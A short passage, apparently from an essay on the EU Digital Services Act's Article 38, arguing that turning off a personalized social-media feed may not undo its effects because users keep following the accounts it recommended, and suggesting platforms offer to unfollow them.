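Even if a personalized feed stays off once a user turns it off, its effects may persist, because people may keep following the accounts it led them to, as they seem to have done on X. A chronological feed would satisfy Article 38 but would still be full of posts from those accounts. A list of the most popular posts would also satisfy it, but could promote the same divisive material to everyone.

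The switch is therefore likely to help people most if they use it as soon as they join. For everyone else, platforms could record which accounts a user followed after a recommendation, and offer to unfollow them all when she turns profiling off. She might well decline, though, because she now likes those accounts.
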